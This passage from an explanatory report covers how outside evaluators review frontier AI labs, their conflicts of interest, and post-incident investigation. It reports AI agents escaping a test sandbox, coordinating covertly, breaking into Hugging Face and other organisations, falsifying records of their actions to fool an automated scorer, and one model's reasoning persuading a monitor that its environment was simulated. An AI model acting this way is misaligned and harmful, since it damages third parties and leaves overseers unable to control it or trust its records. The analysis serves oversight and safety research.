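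This is a real change from early 2026, when Anthropic could veto METR's reviews entirely. A few days before the change, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though one person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

The regulator with the biology filter would benefit least from the change. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. But SecureBio is in the first tier, so Anthropic must approve what it publishes. If SecureBio found a serious weakness in a filter, the public might not hear about it, and the regulator could not tell whether silence meant the review had found nothing. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. METR has published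 reviews of two other sections of the same report, on misalignment and on automated research.

Greater access reduces METR's reliance on what Anthropic chooses to show it. An evaluator that can search internal records may find problems that staff didn't think to mention or preferred not to. But Anthropic still chose METR and decides which evaluators move up a tier, so an evaluator that wants to stay or move up has some reason to remain on good terms with the company.

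Close contact may also lead evaluators to adopt their hosts' outlook. Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to examine its failings. His 2009 report described examiners as too deferential to the banks, even though they did not have to win contracts from them. One employee told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks.

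Six people are also few for the task. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, whereas large banks have whole teams of rotating examiners. If the six can't read everything, they may have to ask Anthropic's staff what is important, and would then again depend on the developer to choose what they see.

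### Accenture and the evaluators' letter

Anthropic's other large arrangement has a more familiar conflict of interest. On 18 September 2026, the company announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide embedded evaluators, led by its specialist AI business, Faculty. The evaluators' tasks include attacking the models, testing their safeguards and checking for unintended behaviour, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic said the two companies were still working out the details.

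Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic said the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

Accenture also sells services based on Anthropic's models. In a joint press release about an earlier deal, the two companies announced a shared business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and develop products together for industries such as health care and finance. A report that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one evaluation contract, but these sales would give it a reason to be lenient even if someone else paid for the evaluation.

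Financial auditors had a similar conflict. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 prohibited auditors from selling many other services to the US listed companies they audit.

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking that evaluators embedded in AI companies meet three minimum conditions for independence. No frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluator. The evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with such companies, and it should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

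Accenture's joint business with Anthropic appears to fail the letter's condition about commercial business. The evaluation fee may meet the condition about payment, as long as Anthropic pays the same amount whatever Accenture finds. But an auditor can still have a financial interest in its verdict because it hopes for another contract, as the earlier example of the $1 million audit shows. The letter's conditions set a minimum and do not remove that incentive.

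METR avoids most of the payment problem. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and in August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. Losing any one developer's cooperation would therefore not threaten its funding, although much of its work depends on access.

Critics have still questioned METR's independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. These ties don't show that METR's verdicts are wrong, and METR has seriously criticized Anthropic's evidence in its reviews. But AI safety donors, researchers and the staff of safety-minded developers often know one another and hold similar views. A reviewer from that circle may be too forgiving of a developer whose aims it shares, and may also exaggerate dangers that outsiders consider unlikely. Disclosing ties lets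 readers consider both possibilities, though it doesn't show which is true.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Anthropic's promise in September by saying that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describes who pays for the work, and thezvi quotes many of the terms.

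| Assessor | What it examines | Payment from OpenAI | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Yes | Only agreed models, periods and questions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Yes | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | No, but it may accept computing credits | Scope of a broader assessment not yet agreed |
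| Transluce | Quality of the tests OpenAI runs after training | No, but it may accept computing credits | No publication of results about internal-only models |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how a company can control a review without vetoing it. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically difficult. It can also redact the evidence behind a conclusion, but it has agreed not to withhold or redact anything just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

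Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If other employees approach it, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

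Suppose an engineer who is not on the approved list knows that somebody switched off a monitor for a week. To tell Apollo, the engineer would have to let OpenAI know about the conversation. If an approved colleague mentioned the problem instead, Apollo would need logs or OpenAI's confirmation before it could publish. This rule reasonably protects OpenAI against rumours, but OpenAI also controls many of the logs that could prove a rumour true.

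Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised the narrow access and the exclusion of OpenAI's internal Slack messages. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Transluce may come closest to checking this in early 2027, when it hopes to study how test results influence decisions to release a model.

OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. OpenAI also said that the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these matters for the board of OpenAI's foundation, can read the full reports and talk directly to the assessors. Assessors can therefore raise an unwelcome finding without going through the managers responsible for the model, but this arrangement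 doesn't inform the regulator.

The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a possible sale is still a much larger incentive than an evaluation fee. Goodfire's public findings would be more credible if the two companies agreed not to discuss a purchase during the evaluation and for some time after it.

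### Three dismissals

Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, about six weeks before it announced the agreements. The company and the researchers disagree about the reason.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR while METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that he was given no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question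 the company's commitment to safety* (2026), both men also say they worry that OpenAI will use the dismissals to reduce its cooperation with outside reviewers.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company as describing a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed in an open letter. OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it would still bring in outside assessors. It gave no further details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The November agreements show that OpenAI did not end its work with METR.

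The dismissals could weaken later reviews even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell reviewers as little as possible. Suppose one in five relevant employees knows of a problem and would mention it in an interview. A reviewer who interviews ten relevant employees has about an 11% chance of not hearing about it. If half the willing employees become too cautious to mention it, that chance rises to about 35%.

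A developer can reduce this fear by stating in writing what employees may tell reviewers. Anthropic says its staff may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks, except for a few named categories of information. A clear rule also protects the company, because the company can show when someone has broken it. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would make it harder for managers to find out who said what.

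### Why developers limit access

Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict what reviewers can see. A detailed account of how a filter works might help an attacker defeat it. Customers have not agreed to let outsiders read their data, and a company that shares legal advice may lose the right to keep it confidential in court. Training methods are commercial secrets. Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture partly because its evaluators may also work for competitors, though it tries to share those details when a question seems important enough.

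Reviewers are also targets for hackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and others later probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. A small non-profit that holds several developers' secrets would still attract thieves, and it probably can't spend as much on security as any of those developers.

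Information with commercial value can also be necessary for judging risk. One person who has dealt with the developers told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions. If a developer trained its model with a new method that makes misconduct harder to notice, that method may be both its most valuable secret and the most important fact in the review.

Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is similar, because even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's material. But this means colleagues can't check the embedded team's conclusions, so readers of the final report have to trust the team's six members.

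A regulator with secure facilities could reduce the need for trust by reading the full report. The developer would then have to justify each redaction to someone who knows what it hides. Publishing how many redactions the regulator accepted and rejected would help outsiders judge whether the developer was protecting trade secrets or hiding embarrassing findings.

### What the rules require

In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to voluntary safety measures. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI is quoted as saying that its November programme supports its commitment under the accord to "independent assessments of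 our safety controls". The programme falls short of Altman's promise of employee-like access, so a developer can claim to meet a general commitment to independent assessment while allowing much less access than it once offered.

Developers that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that may pose systemic risks, in addition to doing their own tests. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search in good time and can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but because the developer runs the search and makes the appointment, it could reject the strictest candidates and still comply with the code.

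California legislators proposed two other approaches in 2025. Assembly Bill 1405, as introduced, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. The original version of Senate Bill 813 would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. If developers could choose among several such bodies, each would have a commercial reason to be less strict than its rivals, much as Gujarat's auditors did before the experiment.

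Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the non-profit body that inspects the auditors of US listed companies. They also recommend standard contract terms, so that developers can't choose a lenient auditor, and compulsory disclosure of financial relationships. An inspecting body would make a careless verdict riskier for the auditor, provided that it re-examined some of the audit work. A body that only checked that auditors had filled in the right forms might have approved QinetiQ's work on the Nimrod.

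### Matching remedies to routes

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator assigns reviewers at random | Developers choosing or rehiring lenient reviewers | All the available reviewers may share the same outlook |
| A central fund pays a fixed fee | Direct financial dependence on the developer | The developer still controls access |
| A ban on other business with the developer | Leniency to protect sales | Reviewers may still hope for jobs there |
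| A waiting period before changing sides | Leniency in return for a job | Friendships and loyalties, and a smaller supply of experts |
| Employee-level access | Reliance on information the developer selects | Close contact may create a shared outlook |
| No veto, and open disputes over redactions | Suppression of unfavourable findings | Readers still can't see the hidden evidence |
| Another team repeats part of the work | Careless or dishonest measurement | Both teams may make the same assumption |
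| Regular rotation of reviewers | Loyalty that grows with familiarity | New reviewers must learn the systems again |

Random assignment would probably be the hardest of these to introduce for frontier AI. Gujarat had plenty of auditors who could measure smoke, but few organisations can investigate how a frontier model was trained. If only three can do the work and one has a business partnership with the developer, the regulator has two left to draw from. A developer could also object that it might have to share its secrets with a reviewer it had good reason to distrust. Letting each side reject one name from a list before the draw would partly address this objection without letting the developer pick its reviewer.

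Central payment is easier, since developers could pay into a common fund according to their revenue or computing power. The fund's managers would also need some protection, because a group of developers that could cut the fund's budget might influence every reviewer at once.

The most serious objection to strict independence is that it can exclude the people who know most. Many of the specialists who understand how frontier models behave in training have worked for a developer, own shares in one or have friends there. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight, and strict rules might leave only a few eligible. In the supply-chain study, better-trained audit teams found more violations. An independent reviewer who can't tell a good test from a bad one may accept the developer's explanation, and so be less independent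 in practice than a knowledgeable reviewer with a declared tie.

Waiting periods between jobs can help keep reviewers independent, but they can also make qualified reviewers harder to find. US law requires members of a financial audit team to wait a year before taking a senior financial job at the company they audited. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for AI in both directions, between industry and audit work. A one-year wait does little harm in accounting, where methods change slowly, but a specialist who spends a year away from frontier AI may no longer know how the newest models work. Specialists may also refuse audit jobs that would close off better-paid work afterwards.

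The regulator could divide the work instead. For the biology filter, a recent employee of the developer could explain how the monitoring system works and where its records are likely to be incomplete. That person would declare any shares and would not vote on the verdict. Biologists without ties to the developer would choose the tests and decide what the results showed. Another team would repeat a fifth of those tests.

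## Investigating after a failure

Suppose that, 14 months after the biology model's release, police search a student's laptop and find a complete weapons protocol that the model provided. The regulator can now examine a real failure instead of a proxy. A single failure is little evidence of how often the filter fails, but investigators can learn a lot from it about what went wrong. This takes experts, because there are several possible causes. Engineers may have left the filter off in one product, the filter may have misjudged the request, or it may have raised an alert that nobody read.

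The investigators should take five steps:

1. Copy the logs, the settings and the exact version of the model before anyone repairs or deletes anything, and keep the copies where the model cannot reach them.
2. Put the events in order, including when each person learned of them.
3. For each event, ask which safety measure should have prevented it, noticed it or limited the damage.
4. Separate measures that were absent from measures that were present and failed.
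5. Look for the same weakness in other models that share the training, the safeguards or the computer systems.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that should have had no open connection to the internet. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes the sequence of events.

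| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents in training start leaving each other messages in a shared internal service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; an internal team notices forbidden access at about this time |
| 26 June | Agents in a hacking test gain administrator control of the service |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the test and advise that the test need not stop |
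| 4–7 July | The service breaks down; staff discover the takeover, rebuild the service and resume testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI had several warnings. Some staff knew in May and June that agents were exchanging messages, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not recognise this in early July. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

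The records also contain some evidence about the cause. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of these were probably impossible. They made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This supports OpenAI's view that impossible tasks pushed agents towards forbidden methods. But agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer they worked, and they may have worked longer on the hardest tasks.

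### Absent, failed or ignored

| Safety measure | State during the tests | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Filters against dangerous hacking requests | Deliberately off | Nothing blocked the agents' requests |
| Isolation from the internet | On | Failed: agents exploited unknown flaws in the shared service |
| Separation of agents from each other | Intended | Failed: the shared service did not keep its users apart |
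| Security alerts | On | Worked on 27 June, but staff let the test continue |
| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | Used mainly for other work | No alarm from this source before the intrusion |

OpenAI switched off the filters to measure what the models could do without them. The intrusion is therefore evidence that the isolation was too weak for models running without filters, not that the filters are weak.

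OpenAI also tested safety measures that were not in place during the incident. In preliminary experiments, the software and instructions it uses in its coding product cut the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task by more than 99%. OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

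These results are encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the incident looked like when it ran the tests, and a monitor that detects a known incident may miss the next one. Staff also have to act on alerts. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in but didn't prevent it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That rule addresses the mistake in June more directly than a better monitor would.

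### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings, and invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

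METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI wrote that the agents tried to find or steal solutions to their exercises, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. If METR is right, much of the reason for the attack would remain even if the solutions were better hidden.

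The two reports also seem to disagree about the records. OpenAI says no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. These falsifications were all small, obvious experiments, and the reports may refer to different logs. But METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and a regulator should ask both to explain the difference.

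METR could not answer the regulator's main question, because OpenAI and METR had agreed that the effectiveness of the safeguards was out of scope. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were also out of scope. METR said only that the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

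The evidence had gaps too:

- OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample can't show how many agents saw the message board and declined to attack. OpenAI later provided a broader set. METR traced 100 random messages to their senders and estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.
- OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to alter them. METR thought significant changes unlikely but couldn't rule them out.
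- OpenAI had locked away the main model for safety. METR therefore couldn't question it, or rerun it to test explanations of what it had done.
- The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Sol made errors and often accepted the agents' own view of events. METR noticed no lies but wasn't confident that it would have detected them.

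METR's account of how the agents cooperated is still strong evidence, because the messages and transcripts can be checked against each other. But its report provides hardly any independent support for OpenAI's claims about which safeguards would have worked.

### Tracing the weakness to other models

On 19 July, a different OpenAI model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control. Investigators therefore have to look for leftover files as well as related models. Finding every related model is also difficult. On 29 July, six days after staff had reported the main model's family shut down, OpenAI found another version of it in use.

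OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, they had no barrier to defeat. Anthropic and its testing partner could have found the error by checking the connections before the tests began.

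The first search missed a group of transcripts. While gathering material for METR in August, Anthropic found them and discovered a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The larger search is more reassuring, but covering every place where a similar incident could have happened matters most.

Anthropic also changed its diagnosis. In July, it considered the break-ins closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. It regretted making such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed.

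Anthropic changed its view partly because of experiments in which it reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and varied the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the targets were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Such tests matter because, as *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues, a harmful action alone does not prove that a model knowingly acted against its developer's wishes.

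Anthropic's tests of its monitors also give reason for caution about OpenAI's. The filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the original break-ins. But a new monitor that reads the models' reasoning would have missed Mythos 5's break-in, because the model's arguments led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

METR's agreement to investigate the four break-ins gives it more access than it had at OpenAI. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information.

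### Late detection and late reporting

A company may be slow to notice an incident or slow to tell anyone about it. OpenAI took about eight days to notice suspicious activity after the Hugging Face break-in began, but it told Hugging Face the next day and the public the day after. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in. The two victims it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything, so without Anthropic's search those break-ins might never have been discovered.

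Other cases concern reporting. According to *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times, OpenAI chose not to disclose that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites until Reuters revealed it. OpenAI also delayed reporting its agents' access to Medicare. An investigator would need to know when the company's systems first recorded that access, when staff understood it, and when the company told the government. Better monitoring would help if staff were slow to understand the access, but if they knew and the company still waited to report it, the remedy would be a reporting deadline.

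### Outcome bias

Someone who knows that the agents went on to attack Hugging Face will find it hard to judge the decision of 27 June fairly. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated the problem in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In five experiments, they gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with the results. In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the decision more highly when the patient survived than when the patient died. Those asked said that results should not affect their ratings, but the results did anyway.

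Suppose stopping OpenAI's test would have cost $50,000 and an intrusion would cost $20 million. If the staff had good reason to put the chance of an intrusion at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss from continuing was $20,000, and continuing was reasonable even though it ended badly. If they should have put it at 1 in 100, the expected loss was $200,000, and continuing would have been a mistake even if nothing had happened. To decide which estimate was justified, an investigator has to find out what the staff knew, including how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

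The outcome is still useful evidence about the risk. If a regulator had thought the two probabilities equally likely, one intrusion would raise its confidence in the higher one from 50% to about 91%. The regulator should use that figure when it judges the next alert, but it can't expect the staff to have known it in June. To limit the bias, it could give a second panel the facts from 27 June, disguised and mixed with other alerts, and ask which tests the panel would have stopped.

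Good outcomes can mislead in the same way. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, and in July Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. When the company later reran parts of the incident, the model usually continued the attack, so it had probably stopped by luck the first time.

### What air accident investigators have

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, wanted OpenAI to give outsiders "NTSB-level access". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents in the United States. It is independent of the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. For the same reason, a regulator that approved the biology filter should not lead the investigation into why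 it failed.

Airlines have to notify the safety board of an accident immediately. The board can take charge of the wreckage, demand records and compel witnesses to testify, and it publishes its own conclusions. METR had no such powers. OpenAI invited it, set the period and supplied the data, and could redact any non-public information except the broad terms of the work. METR said that OpenAI had been forthcoming and that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. But it also acknowledged that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had affected its decisions about drafting and redactions. The safety board doesn't have this worry, because an airline cannot refuse an investigation.

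The safety board also relies on companies' own experts, asking manufacturers and airlines to supply specialists because few others know the aircraft well enough. The main difference is that the board remains in charge and decides which questions to ask.

Air accident investigators also avoid assigning blame. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and US law bars the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Courts and regulators can still punish wrongdoing in separate proceedings. Pilots and engineers therefore have less to fear from telling investigators about a mistake.

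Anthropic called its July review "blameless", but that gave its staff no legal protection. OpenAI's staff had no legal protection either, and the company later dismissed METR's main contact there, for disputed reasons.

AI investigators have one advantage over the safety board, which cannot repeat a crash with one fact changed. Anthropic could do almost exactly that with its models. METR could not do it with the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had made that model inaccessible. A public body with legal powers and a secure laboratory could have required OpenAI to hand over a copy, then tested how it would have behaved with the missing safeguards switched on.

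## Combining measurements and reviews into a verdict

The regulator now has measurements of the biology filter, a panel's review of it and a report on one failure. To combine them, the regulator has to decide how much each one should change its judgment. An expert's approval is evidence, just as a test result is, but it is strong evidence only if the expert would probably have rejected an unsafe model.

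### What an approval is worth

An approval counts by the ratio of its probability if the model is safe to its probability if the model is unsafe:

odds of safety after = odds of safety before × P(approval if safe) ÷ P(approval if unsafe)

Suppose the regulator starts at even odds that a model is safe, and an independent reviewer approves 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. A safe model is then 4.5 times as likely to be approved as an unsafe one, so an approval makes the odds 4.5 to 1 that the model is safe, a probability of about 82%. For a captured reviewer who approves 95% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones, the ratio is only about 1.2.

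| Reviewer | Chance that the model is safe after an approval | Chance that it is unsafe after a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 82% | 89% |
| Captured | 54% | 80% |

A rejection from the captured reviewer is still strong evidence that a model is unsafe, because this reviewer rejects 20% of unsafe models but only 5% of safe ones. A regulator that ignored captured reviewers would lose this evidence.

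The same ratio applies to periods without a visible catastrophe. If an unsafe model causes one such catastrophe a year on average, as in the earlier calculation, the captured reviewer's approval is as strong evidence of safety as about nine weeks without one, and the independent reviewer's approval is as strong as about 18 months without one.

In *Assurance 2.0*, which describes a method for building and checking safety cases, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) trace this way of weighing evidence to the wartime codebreakers Alan Turing and Jack Good. They mostly advise against expressing the weight of evidence in numbers, and think that rough grades such as "low" and "high" bring much of the benefit. The percentages for the two reviewers are invented. A regulator would have to estimate real ones, for example from how many planted mistakes a reviewer finds.

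An overall verdict can hide weak evidence, as in METR's May 2026 review, so the regulator should weigh each claim separately. Six outside reviewers did this in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, and chose one of five grades from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". They found moderate support for the claim that the model was less stealthy than top humans on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that this was also true in real use.

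### Evidence counted twice

If a second reviewer with the same track record also approves, and the two reviewers make their mistakes independently, the odds rise to about 20 to 1, a probability of 95%. If the second reviewer only read the same test results and would approve whenever the first did, the probability stays at 82%.

In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) calculated how much a second argument can raise confidence in a claim. In one example, each argument has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption, and would justify 90% confidence if its assumption were true. One argument alone therefore justifies 81% confidence. Adding the second raises this to 89.1% if both assumptions are false 1% of the time, and to 85.5% if both are false 5% of the time. If the assumptions are always false together, confidence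 stays at 81%.

Often nobody knows how far two arguments overlap. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) show that two arguments that each justify 49% confidence could together justify anything from 49% (if they rule out the same doubts) to 98% (if they rule out entirely different ones). *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes adding the support from independent sources and averaging it when the sources depend on each other.

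Favourable evidence can even reduce confidence. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a software system that engineers both tested and checked by mathematical proof. In one plausible case, the second argument cut the remaining doubt to a third. In other cases, an entirely favourable second argument left less confidence than the first alone. This could happen with the filter if a grading program found no dangerous answers among a million. Biologists who expected a few might conclude that the program could not recognise them, and then doubt all its other results.

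A reviewer who relies on the developer's tests can still strengthen the evidence by checking them. In an invented example from Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report, 98.5% of correct systems pass a test, but so do 33% of faulty ones. Starting from even odds, a pass raises the probability that the system is correct to about 75%. If engineers first confirm that the system's specification is clear enough to write good tests from, only 13% of faulty systems pass, and a pass raises the probability to about 88%. Because the reviewer's check strengthens the existing test result rather than adding a second one, the regulator should count that result once, at the higher weight. The regulator can spot such overlaps by asking reviewers to list the evidence behind each conclusion.

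### Which method should lead

Whether measurement or expert review should lead depends on how often the harm occurs and whether anyone would see it.

| What the regulator is judging | What should lead | What the other method checks |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, measurable harms, such as bad answers to distressed users | Measurement: rates before and after a change, or a staged rollout | Experts check whether the graders are right and whether the measured answers matter to users |
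| Rare misuse, such as help with biological weapons | Expert review of the whole argument | Timed attacks, on-off tests and counts of precursors check each claim that can be tested |
| Hidden misbehaviour by the model | Expert review with access to training records and the model's internals | Planted breaches show how much the monitors catch, and replayed tasks show how the model acts when it is less likely to suspect a test |
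| Security against theft of the model's files | Expert review, including attempts to steal them | Staged thefts show how often and how quickly the alarms work |
| Internal governance | Expert review of records, with staff interviews | Measurements show what share of sampled rules staff follow and how long they take to act on alerts |

Experts lead in four of the five rows because the outcome is rare or hidden, not because their judgement is especially accurate. Measurement is still important in each of those rows because it can prove a specific expert claim wrong.

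For hidden misbehaviour, bad results should usually count for more than good ones. A clean result is weak evidence, since the model may behave well only when it recognises a test. A model caught deleting logs has shown that it can and sometimes will do this, though investigators still need to find out whether it thought the situation was real. A year without a known theft is also weak evidence of good security, because a thief who copies the model's files leaves the originals in place.

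Governance needs its own row because a model can pass every test and still be unsafe if the company running it is careless. Reviewers criticised DeepMind's safety case for relying only on tests of the product. They point out that regulators in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices also expect evidence about how the company works.

### When measurements and reviewers disagree

If the filter does well in tests but a reviewer rejects it, the regulator should first find out what kind of objection the reviewer has, rather than simply average the test results and the review. Bloomfield and Rushby call a reason to doubt a safety case a defeater, and distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a jailbreak that gets a protocol past the filter. An undercutting defeater leaves open whether the claim is true but shows that the evidence doesn't support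 it, for example because the red team attacked last year's version of the filter.

The regulator can have someone try the reviewer's jailbreak. If it works, the reviewer was right, even if the average results were good. If it fails, the regulator can reject the objection and record why. If the complaint is that the tests used last year's version, the developer has to test the current one, because more tests of the same kind cannot resolve it.

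Some objections can't be settled before the regulator has to decide. For example, a reviewer may doubt that novices with 40 hours represent a group with six months, when there is no time to run a six-month test. The regulator can then accept a weaker claim that the evidence supports. When Britain assessed the Sizewell B nuclear plant, regulators were not confident that its protection software would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but they were prepared to accept once in 1,000. Similarly, the regulator could accept that the filter stops most novices for 40 hours and require other measures, such as identity checks for users who ask about pathogens, to protect against more persistent attackers.

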